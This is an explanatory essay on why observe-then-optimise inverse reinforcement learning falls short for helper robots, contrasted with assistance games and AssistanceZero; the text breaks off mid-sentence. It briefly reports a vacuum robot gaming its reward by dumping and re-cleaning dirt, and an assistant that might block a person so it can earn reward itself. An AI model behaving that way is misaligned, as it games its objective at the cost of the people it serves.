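# Why inverse reinforcement learning from observation falls short for robots that work with people

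## What inverse reinforcement learning does and what cooperation adds

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from their recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a numerical score for how well things are going, and searches for behaviour that makes the score high. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998. Control theorists had worked on a version of it since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) treats the two as one field. IRL appeals to roboticists because people can often demonstrate a task that they could not program.

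A robot that shares a home or workplace with people needs to find out what they want, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an obvious way to do so. Used alone, however, IRL treats the robot only as an observer, which causes most of the method's problems in shared work.

### A kitchen as a decision process

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. For a person making a morning drink, the *state* is everything relevant about the kitchen at one moment, such as whether the kettle is full, whether it is hot and what is in the cup. The *actions* are what the person can do next, such as filling the kettle, reaching for the coffee grinder or opening the tea tin. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state after each action. For example, switching on a full kettle nearly always leads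 to hot water but occasionally blows a fuse. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

The *reward* is a number assigned to what happens, for example plus 4 for the right drink in hand and a small deduction for every minute of fuss. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state.

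IRL also needs the *value* of an action, written Q\*, which is the total reward a person can expect from taking that action now and choosing as well as possible from then on. Opening the tea tin by mistake has a somewhat lower value for a coffee drinker than reaching for the grinder, because they can put the tin back and start again.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the policy must be found. In IRL, the observer knows the states, actions and dynamics, has a sample of behaviour, and must infer the reward. The unknown part is called the reward parameter, θ, which the person knows and the robot does not. It can be a single label ("coffee" or "tea") or a list of weights on strength, heat, speed and mess.

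### From one action to a belief

To learn θ from behaviour, the robot needs an assumption about how θ produces behaviour. The simplest is that people always take the best action. This is too brittle, because one slip of the hand would then rule out the true reward for good. The common replacement is to assume that the person is *noisily rational* (also called Boltzmann-rational): better actions are exponentially more likely, and worse ones still happen. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of action *a* in state *s* as

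$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';\theta)}}$$

The number α measures confidence in the person's ability to choose well. At α = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing about what they want by watching them. As α grows, the model approaches one in which the person always chooses the best action.

Bayes' rule then turns the formula around. The robot starts with a prior probability for each θ, multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that θ, and rescales so that the results sum to one:

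$$P(\theta \mid s, a) \propto P(a \mid s, \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

The outcome is the robot's *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

Suppose the robot initially considers two candidates, coffee and tea, equally likely, and α = 1. The values below are invented but fit the kitchen example. A false start lowers the value by 2 for the coffee drinker and by 1 for the tea drinker.

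| If the person wants | Value of reaching for the grinder | Value of opening the tea tin | Probability of reaching for the grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 2 | e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 0.88 |
| Tea | 3 | 4 | e³ / (e³ + e⁴) = 0.27 |

When the person reaches for the grinder, the robot's belief in coffee rises from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), which is 0.77. If the person does the same the next morning, it rises to 0.91. A robot that assumed α = 3 would have reached 0.95 after the first morning. How fast the robot becomes sure depends on how reliable it assumes the person is, as well as on what the person does.

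Multiplying one morning's evidence by the next is valid only under two conditions, which Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly. The person must be trying to maximise their own total reward, and their policy must not change with time or in response to what has happened before. A person who notices that the robot has misunderstood and exaggerates their next movement to correct it breaks the second condition.

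Many uses of IRL then reduce the belief to a single reward. The robot can take the most probable θ, which after one morning is coffee, or it can average the candidate rewards, weighted by belief. The two methods can lead to different actions. Suppose the robot can make coffee, make tea or only boil the kettle. The right drink is worth 4, the wrong one is worth −4, and hot water is worth 2.5 to either kind of drinker. If the robot uses the most probable θ, it makes coffee. Under the average reward, coffee is worth 0.77 × 4 − 0.23 × 4, or about 2.1, so the robot boils the kettle. After the second morning, coffee is worth about 3.3 on average, so the robot makes coffee with either method.

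Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner that must settle on one policy now should choose the policy that is best for the average reward under its belief. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so this policy also has the highest average value under that belief.

### How the main variants differ

In all IRL, a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. IRL methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

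Max-margin methods pick the reward under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. Maximum-entropy methods use a model in which a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward and paths with equal reward are equally probable. They then fit one set of reward weights by maximum likelihood. Bayesian methods start from a prior over rewards and return a distribution instead of a single reward.

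Scoring whole paths leads to different predictions than scoring single actions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) consider three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model scores whole paths and gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the noisily rational formula at each junction gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others, only because of where the routes fork.

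They tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.7% for the better version of the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road. Most of the gain over the fastest-road model therefore came from learning what drivers care about, and little came from the choice of learning method.

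### Watch, fit, maximise

The standard way to turn IRL into a working robot is to watch demonstrations, fit one reward, and then maximise that reward with no further learning. We can call this the *observe-then-optimise pipeline*. Osa and colleagues compare it with an alternative, behavioural cloning, which skips the reward and copies the mapping from situations to actions.

The classic reason for inferring a reward instead of copying movements is that the reward still applies when circumstances change. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses motorway driving as its example. Repeating a skilled driver's exact path is useless because the traffic is different each time. Writing the reward by hand is not much better. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive competently but could not confidently say how much weight a driver should put on following distance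 against speed, or on staying in the middle lane. Engineers with this problem tend to adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right.

Their algorithm is a simple example of the pipeline. It describes each state by a list of features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights θ. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum applied to the discounted total of each feature the policy collects over time. Any policy that matches the expert's totals therefore has the same value as the expert's policy, whatever θ is. The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin drops below a chosen tolerance.

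Abbeel and Ng proved that this loop ends after a limited number of rounds and yields a policy, possibly a random mixture of those it found, that performs within the tolerance of the expert on the expert's unknown reward. The loop need not recover that reward. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only doing the expert's job with the expert's actions in the expert's environment, and a robot that works beside the expert has a different job.

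The pipeline once looked like a route to aligned machines, meaning machines whose actions serve what people actually value. People worried about badly written objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the best policy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up. If a machine could learn the objective by watching people, nobody would have to write it down. In the early and middle 2010s, some researchers sketched a plan to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train a powerful system to maximise the inferred reward. They knew the plan was naive, but it was not obvious which parts would fail.

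### Two players, one reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed including the robot in the model. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot act in the same world and share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in their 2016 paper, and much of the literature still uses that name. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell illustrated the change with a morning routine. The robot watches the person get up, wash and fetch a coffee. The next day, it makes the coffee while the person is washing.

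Formally, the game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

where H stands for the human and R, as a superscript, for the robot. In the kitchen its parts are as follows.

- $S$ is the set of world states, as before.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the person and to the robot. They need not match: the person can drink the coffee, and the robot cannot.
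- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of the next state, which now depends on what both of them do.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the shared reward.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come. Both players know this distribution.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Play begins with a draw of the starting state and θ. The person sees both, and the robot sees only the state. At every step the two choose their actions, each sees what the other did, and the same reward counts for both. The robot's policy can use the whole history of play but never θ itself, so whatever it knows about θ comes from the prior and from what it has watched the person do. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that both players want to be large as

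$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n\right]$$

where $r_1$ is the shared reward at the first step, $r_2$ the reward at the second, and so on up to the last step, $n$. In words, $J$ is the expected discounted total of the shared reward when the person follows policy $\pi^H$ and the robot follows $\pi^R$. A *best response* for one player is a policy that makes $J$ as large as possible while the other player's policy stays fixed.

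This definition gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, though it explicitly requires neither. The robot needs to learn because it is trying to maximize a reward it does not know, and the person benefits from teaching because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both. An earlier framework by Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal MDP, also had a helper that was unsure of the goal, but it modelled the person as part of the environment. A person modelled that way behaves however the designer assumed and has no reason to adapt to the robot.

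IRL is still the right method in the new setting if the person gives an *expert demonstration*, that is, maximises their own reward as if no robot were learning from them, and the robot then has to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's best response in this case is to use IRL to form a belief about θ and then maximise the average reward under that belief. They also prove that a person who wants the best joint result would not always demonstrate this way.

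CIRL is deliberately simple. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it is the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games, and that the real situation involves many people and wants that change over time. Still, θ can be very complex. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to represent the complete plan of a house in the video game Minecraft, and suggest that for a programming assistant it could be the set of tests the finished code must pass. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a version in which the two parties meet repeatedly and the assistant observes only the human's actions. This generality requires more computation, since the robot now has to plan over its own uncertainty.

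### Where the pipeline goes wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two flaws in having a robot observe a person, infer their reward and act on it. One is that the robot may adopt the person's reward as its own. For example, a robot that infers from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee should not come to want coffee itself. The researchers consider this flaw obvious and easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of serving the person's reward.

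They consider the other flaw harder to repair. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as though unobserved, so it does not account for teaching. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee in front of a passive robot never shows it where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. Adding noise to the model does not help much, because a noisily rational person makes mistakes but does not make them on purpose to get a point across. Hadfield-Menell noted in the interview with Filan that under plain IRL a person cannot use language to describe a goal to the machine, and can only show it how they would like it to talk.

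A further criticism of the observe-then-optimise pipeline, drawn from wider work on assistance, is that it acts on an estimate of the reward as if the estimate were certain. Laidlaw and colleagues make this criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a chatbot towards responses that human raters prefer. They argue that training for highly rated single answers discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant or hedging when the request is unclear. The observe-then-optimise pipeline has the same structure, because it also fits a reward first and then optimises for it.

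Not every IRL algorithm discards uncertainty about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir objected in 2007 that researchers treated IRL as a search for one reward, when the evidence rarely singles one out. Their method keeps a probability distribution over rewards, but the pipeline then reduces it to a single reward. This does no harm if the robot will never learn anything more, because it can then do no better than act on the average reward. It matters when the robot could still watch for another morning, or ask, before it starts grinding beans.

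## Deciding whether the robot should copy the person or help them

A robot that has watched someone make breakfast can imitate them in at least three ways. It can copy their actions, reaching for the coffee grinder whenever they would. It can adopt their reward as its own, so that it tries to get coffee for itself. Or it can take over their role, doing the job they were about to do when they needed help with a different one. These mistakes have separate causes, and IRL reliably prevents only the copying of actions, because the robot works out new behaviour from the inferred reward and can, for example, look for instant coffee if the grinder breaks.

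Whether the robot adopts the person's reward as its own depends on how the designer words the features in that reward. Suppose the person's behaviour points to a weight of plus 4 on the feature "whoever is acting has coffee". While the person acts, the feature refers to the person having coffee. When the robot maximises the same formula, the feature refers to the robot having coffee, so if only one cup is left, the robot competes with the person for it. This wording does no harm for a self-driving car. The features in Abbeel and Ng's motorway example describe the car, and a passenger wants the car to manage its own lane and following distance as a good driver would. The wording matters when the person and the robot share a space and the person wants the robot to do something different from what they do themselves.

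Nothing in IRL prevents a robot from taking over the person's role when it should be helping them. IRL models only one decision-maker, so the best policy in that model is to do the person's job.

### A fixed objective and what it leaves open

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose solving this by giving the robot a fixed objective of serving the person's reward. Learning then changes what the robot believes about that reward, and therefore what it does, but the reward is still the person's. If the person gives up coffee for tea, the robot makes tea and is no worse off. The shared reward in an assistance game already works this way. The feature in the reward becomes "the person has coffee", which means the same thing whether the person or the robot is acting.

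The robot still has to work out what it can usefully do. Suppose a breakfast tray needs a pot of coffee and a plate of toast, and each takes one worker five minutes of full attention. The reward is 20 for a finished tray, minus 1 for each minute of waiting and 2 for each surplus pot or plate, since that food is wasted. Someone working alone makes the coffee first, because toast goes cold faster. The robot has watched this many times, and the kitchen has enough equipment for two workers.

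| What the robot does | First five minutes | Next five minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Person makes coffee | Person makes toast | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Copies the person | Both make coffee | Both make toast | 20 − 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Does the other job | Person makes coffee, robot makes toast | Tray already finished | 20 − 5 = 15 |

The copying robot is worse than no robot at all, even if it estimates the reward perfectly. If it fits the right weights and then computes the best policy for a lone worker, it will also start with coffee, because the lone worker's model has no state in which somebody else is already making it. A helper should start with toast, but none of the demonstrations start that way.

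A designer could handle the breakfast example by taking the fitted reward, adding a prediction of what the person will do next, and planning the robot's part around that prediction. The fault is therefore arguably in the planning rather than in the IRL step. But the prediction and the two-worker model both come from outside IRL, and a designer who adds them, along with the fixed objective, has built most of an assistance game.

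The robot's body also matters, even when it works alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two items, in any mix. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.52, the person does best by making two paperclips, which are worth 1.04, because one of each item is worth only 1. For the robot, 90 paperclips are worth 46.8 and a mixed batch is worth 50, because splitting the work yields ten more items. A mixed batch is the robot's best choice for any θ between about 0.44 and 0.56, while the person never gains by mixing. A robot that copied the person's choice would therefore make 90 paperclips when it should make the mixed batch, which it would choose if it knew θ. Learning θ that precisely is harder, because a person working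 alone makes two paperclips for every value above 0.5.

### AssistanceZero and the unknown house

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this kind of helper on a much larger problem, with more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments with assistance games. In their Minecraft task, a person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Only the person can see the finished design. Each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which comes to more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. The reward is the reduction in the number of place and break actions still needed to finish the house, so a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, whoever places it. The designs come from a collection of houses that people built when asked to build whatever they liked, and the researchers kept some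 back for testing.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. The resulting assistant could build a house when it knew the design, but contributed essentially nothing when the design was hidden. They think the feedback was too noisy, because the shared reward also depends on what the person does and a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the feedback is that placing blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant stops placing them.

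Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training term that encouraged correct ones, raised its share of the house to about 7%. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous. Because the assistant is rewarded for placing blocks itself rather than for getting the house built, it may gain by stopping the person from placing a block and then placing it instead. This is a version of the rivalry over the last cup of coffee.

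AssistanceZero, the algorithm that did work, separates predicting from planning. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations and averages the results. AlphaZero's search needs to know what follows each move and how good the outcome is. A Minecraft helper knows neither, since the next state depends on the person and the reward depends on a house it cannot see. The AssistanceZero network therefore has four outputs:

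- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- for every location in the grid, a probability for each type of block that might belong there
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

In each simulated continuation, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws one for the person from the predicted probabilities, and works out the resulting grid. It then scores the step by the average reward under the predicted goal:

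$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $h$ is the history of play so far, and $h'$ is that history plus the two new actions. Summing over 10^400 houses one at a time is impossible, but the reward for a block depends only on what belongs in that location, so predictions for each location are enough.

For example, suppose an empty location has a 0.7 chance of being stone in the finished house. Placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the assistant gains by doing it. If the chance were 0.4, the average would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait until it knew more. Some work needs very little knowledge of the design. The assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has marked the outline of the house, but decorations depend on details it may not have seen yet.

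The network learns all four outputs from practice games with a simulated person. In the first comparison, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's place and break actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, so its lead over PPO did not come from extra computation during play. Without the part of the network that carries information from earlier steps, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero.

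To build a simulated person, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half with the person working alone and half with an experienced player helping. Real people finished 80% of the house in ten minutes. A model trained only to maximise reward finished almost all of it, and a model trained only to copy the recordings finished 41%. The best compromise used the copying model to propose actions and a search to choose among them, and it finished 75%. Assistants trained with the pure reward maximisers as partners performed worst when paired with other simulated people. This is some evidence, at least in this game, against relying on the noisily rational model from IRL as a practice partner.

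### How the imitators compared

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. The first, a pretrained imitator, learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the design hidden. It takes over the person's role by predicting what they will do next and doing it for them when it is confident enough, much as the coding tool GitHub Copilot completes a line of code. The researchers made the second assistant by training the pretrained imitator further on the recordings of the experienced player helping. They tried 540 combinations of training settings to find the best version.

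| Assistant | Simulated person's place and break actions | House finished overall | Part built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Pretrained imitator | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Imitator fine-tuned on a human helper | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Both imitators saved the simulated person about 2% of their work, while AssistanceZero saved 27%. Predicting the person's next block should help little, because the prediction is most reliable when the person is about to place that block anyway. The fine-tuned imitator's poor result is more surprising, because it was trained to copy a helper.

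In a study with real players, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On average, they rated the imitator's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several noticed how it responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It used the correction as evidence of how high the wall should be, whereas copying the player's action would only have broken one more block somewhere.

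The comparison leaves out two important baselines, IRL and full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An IRL assistant for this task might observe the person's first moves, guess the single most probable house and then build it. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of AssistanceZero's lead comes from considering several possible houses and how much comes from having any goal to plan towards. For RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would have had to compare single actions. More than half of these are usually just movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

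There was also little data on human helpers. The fine-tuned imitator learned the helper's role from nine sessions with one helper, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. More recordings might have narrowed the gap. I therefore read the result as good evidence that planning beats imitation when helper data is scarce and goals vary widely, but only indirect evidence about IRL.

### What robot makers do now

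Robot makers rely heavily on imitation. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual method, teleoperation, in which a person uses controls to move the robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the robot's joints and the view from its cameras. A model then learns to predict the robot's next movement from the joint and camera data, which is called behavioural cloning. Every recording needs a robot and an operator, which makes the method expensive, and the operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching. Companies still use it widely, and some run buildings full of operators.

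Teleoperation recordings closely match what the robot can do, because the demonstrator used the robot's own body. But teleoperation doesn't by itself determine whether the robot learns to do a task or to help a person do it. If the operator folds a shirt alone, the robot learns to fold shirts alone.

The leading systems are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a 2026 review, describes the progression from RT-1, which scaled up imitation learning, to RT-2, which added training on images and text from the web. Google DeepMind (2026) lists images, text, and robot sensor and action data as the training material for its smaller Gemini Robotics On-Device model, but does not separate teleoperated demonstrations from other recordings. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole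 body intelligence to robots* that the next version can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

The teamwork in that announcement is between robots. The tests involving people cover safety, such as whether the robot notices someone nearby and stops if they come too close, and whether it asks for help when it is unsure. A robot can pass all of these tests and still copy a person instead of helping them, for example by making a second pot of coffee after the person has made one.

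For some jobs, the choice between copying and helping hardly matters. Google DeepMind released a further model in November 2026, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable of this type. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that a humanoid robot running it sorted car parts at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, picking metal brackets out of bins and putting them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time after a few weeks of extra training. The companies call the project a proof of concept and have not published the number of trials. Because the robot does the whole sorting job itself, a good demonstration of the job also shows what the robot should do. Imitation is enough here if the recordings cover the situations the robot will meet.

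### Imitating a helper

A robot can also learn to help by imitation if the demonstrator plays the helper. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Assist* that nearly all work on vision-language-action models has aimed at robots that act alone. They trained theirs to assist a person, using 100 demonstrations in which one person assembled something at a table while another teleoperated a robot arm to fetch parts and hand over tools. In one task, the person bolts a seat and a back onto a small chair in either order, and the robot has to see which part they have started on and offer the right screwdriver and bolts.

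The better of the two models, a version of π0.5 that already had broad training in robot manipulation, completed every step in all ten trials of this task. The other model lacked that training and succeeded only when the person assembled the parts in one of the two orders, although the demonstrations were split evenly between the two orders.

The successful model had a fault too. It handed things over too early. Models of this kind plan movements in short bursts, here of 16 time steps. A burst recorded just before the person reached out for a screwdriver begins with the person still busy and ends with the robot moving towards them. The model therefore learns to sometimes start a handover while the person is busy. It copies the helper's movements without learning that the helper made them because the person was ready.

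Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by finding the places where the robot had waited during the demonstrations and steering it back towards them. In a small test with a person sitting still for five minutes, the robot made an average of seven premature moves without the steering and none with it.

They then asked 16 people to assemble a model radio with two versions of the robot. One carried out longer bursts of movement with steering, and the other replanned more often without it. Everyone finished the radio with both versions. The steered version was faster and had fewer failures that needed a reset, and 11 people preferred it, though it bumped into people's hands more often. Both versions were imitators, and nobody worked alone or with a robot that planned around their goals, so the study shows that a robot trained by imitation can be a usable helper but not how it compares with those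 alternatives.

An, Yang and Katzschmann (2025) took a related approach in *Robotic Assistant*, training their model to predict the position of the collaborator's hand as well as the robot's own movements. This gives the robot some information about what the person is doing, but much less than knowing the person's reward would.

These helpers did much better than the fine-tuned imitator in Minecraft, probably in large part because of the tasks. Xu and colleagues had 100 demonstrations of a task with a known end product, and chose tasks in which one look at the table was enough to tell what the person needed. In Minecraft, the assistant had to infer the design of an unfamiliar house from everything the player had done so far. Imitation may be enough if a designer can record a helper doing a job with few variations. If people will want things from the robot that no helper has demonstrated,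 it needs some way to infer what they want and plan its own part.

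## Demonstrators who know the robot is learning

Someone making breakfast in front of a robot may behave differently because the robot is there. They might open a cupboard only to show the robot where the spare coffee beans are. A robot that learns by IRL has to assume something about how often people do this, because the person could be opening the cupboard either to get beans or to teach the robot.

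Researchers in plan recognition, the task of working out what someone is trying to do from their actions, have had names for the two cases since 1981. In *keyhole recognition*, the person does not know or does not care that anyone is watching. In *intended recognition*, the person arranges their actions so that the observer will understand them. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, credits both terms to Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, who worked on question-answering systems. They wrote in *Beyond question answering* (1982) that users expect such a system to respond to their unstated goals. A typed question is a case of intended recognition because the user wrote it to be understood.

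Kautz's theory covers the keyhole case. In one of his examples, an observer who sees someone fetch a gun can conclude only that the person is going to hunt or rob a bank. If the person then goes to a bank, robbery is the simplest explanation, though they might be cashing a cheque on the way to the woods. A hunter who knew about the observer could hold up a hunting licence, which wouldn't help them catch a deer but would make robbery a much less likely explanation.

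Keyhole recognition includes cases where people know about the surveillance and ignore it, according to Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*. A survey by Masters and Vered (2021), *What's the Context?*, adds a third type, deceptive recognition, in which the person tries to hide their goal. They found that researchers who do not specify a type have usually assumed the keyhole case, and that the literature on deception uses the term "naive" for an observer who always assumes it.

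Standard IRL, like keyhole recognition, assumes that people act without regard to an observer. In the noisily rational formula, the probability of an action depends on its value to the person under their own reward, with no term for an observer. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, describe a person who plans this way as oblivious to anyone watching. The assumption suits the Pittsburgh taxi drivers whose GPS records Ziebart and colleagues used, since the drivers had little reason to drive for the benefit of a route-prediction model. It is much less suitable for a person training their own kitchen robot, who knows the robot is learning from what they do.

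### The paperclips-and-staples game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who wants the best joint result should sometimes depart from expert demonstration, even if the robot expects it. Their proof uses the earlier example of paperclips and staples, which is small enough to solve by hand.

As before, the person makes two items and the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Paperclips are worth θ and staples are worth 1 − θ. The robot now acts after watching the person, and it initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The score is the total value of everything the two make.

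Suppose first that the person demonstrates as an expert and considers only their own two items. They make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. At exactly 0.5 all three choices tie, so only then might an expert make one of each.

A robot that expects an expert can use this to estimate θ. After seeing two paperclips, it infers that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. At that average, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and a mixed batch is worth 50, so it makes 90 paperclips. After seeing two staples, it makes 90 staples for the same reason. If it saw one of each, it would conclude that θ is 0.5 and make the mixed batch, which is then worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 items of one kind.

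Now suppose that the person knows how the robot will respond. Each of their three choices then leads to a known total.

| Person makes | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each is the best choice when 51 is larger than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which means θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

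At θ = 0.49, for example, an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. A person who makes one of each earns 1 on their own turn, 0.02 less than the expert, but the robot then makes the mixed batch and the total is 51, about 4 more.

The robot has no reason to change its responses if it finds out what the person is doing. When it sees one of each, it can now infer that θ is in the middle range, where the average is still 0.5, so the mixed batch is still best. When it sees two paperclips, it can infer that θ is above 0.554, so making 90 paperclips is an even better choice than before. The person's policy and the robot's are therefore best responses to each other.

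The result also holds if the robot does not treat the person as a perfect expert. A robot that expects a noisily rational person with α = 1 still makes 90 paperclips after the person makes two paperclips, 90 staples after two staples, and the mixed batch after one of each, so the person's best choice for each θ does not change.

### How much teaching gains

The gain of 4 at θ = 0.49 is close to the largest possible in this game. Averaged over all values of θ, the benefit is much smaller. With an expert, the person's items are worth 1.5 on average and the robot's are worth 67.5, a total of 69.00. With a person who teaches, the average is

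$$2\int_{51/92}^{1} 92\,\theta \, d\theta \;+\; \frac{10}{92}\times 51 \;=\; 63.73 + 5.54 \;=\; 69.27$$

The integral covers the cases where the person makes two paperclips, and doubling it adds the matching cases for staples. The last term covers the middle range, which has probability 10/92. If the robot knew θ from the start, the person could make whatever they liked, and the average would be 69.28.

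Teaching therefore raises the average by about 0.4%. This gain is small because the total loss from the robot's ignorance is only 0.28, and teaching removes about 98% of it. The person departs from expert behaviour in about 11% of games and gains 2.5 on average when they do. Nearly all of the remaining loss is the small amount of value the person gives up on their own turn to teach.

A demonstrator can also teach too much. To illustrate another result, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. The robot would respond with the mixed batch in all of those cases, including many where 90 of one kind would be worth more. The average total would then be 68.11, lower than with an expert who never teaches.

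The theorem shows that in some games, a person's best response to an IRL robot is not expert demonstration. One example is enough to prove this, and the theorem doesn't establish how common such games are or how much teaching usually helps. A small change to the game removes the benefit of teaching entirely. If the robot could make only 90 paperclips or 90 staples, it would need to know only whether θ is above 0.5, which it could already learn from an expert's choice.

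The benefit would be much larger if the robot could make 67 of each kind instead of 50. An expert's choices would still lead it to make 90 of one kind, so the average would still be 69.00. A person teaching the robot would make one of each for any θ between about 0.26 and 0.74, and the average would rise to 74.26, a gain of nearly 8%. The value of teaching depends on whether the robot has a good option that expert behaviour would never lead it to choose, which is more likely when the robot's abilities differ greatly from the person's.

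The theorem describes what a person should do if they know how the robot will interpret each action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still take it as a reason to expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly. They warn designers to plan for this, because wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software failures.

### Computing an instructive demonstration

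Checking every case is enough to find the person's best response in a game with three actions, but larger tasks have far too many possible demonstrations for that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore developed an approximate method for a robot that uses maximum-entropy IRL and a reward that is a weighted sum of features.

Such a robot looks for weights under which a noisy demonstrator would, on average, collect the same feature totals as the demonstration it saw. A person who wants the robot to find the true weights should therefore give a demonstration whose totals match that average. The method picks the path τ by the rule

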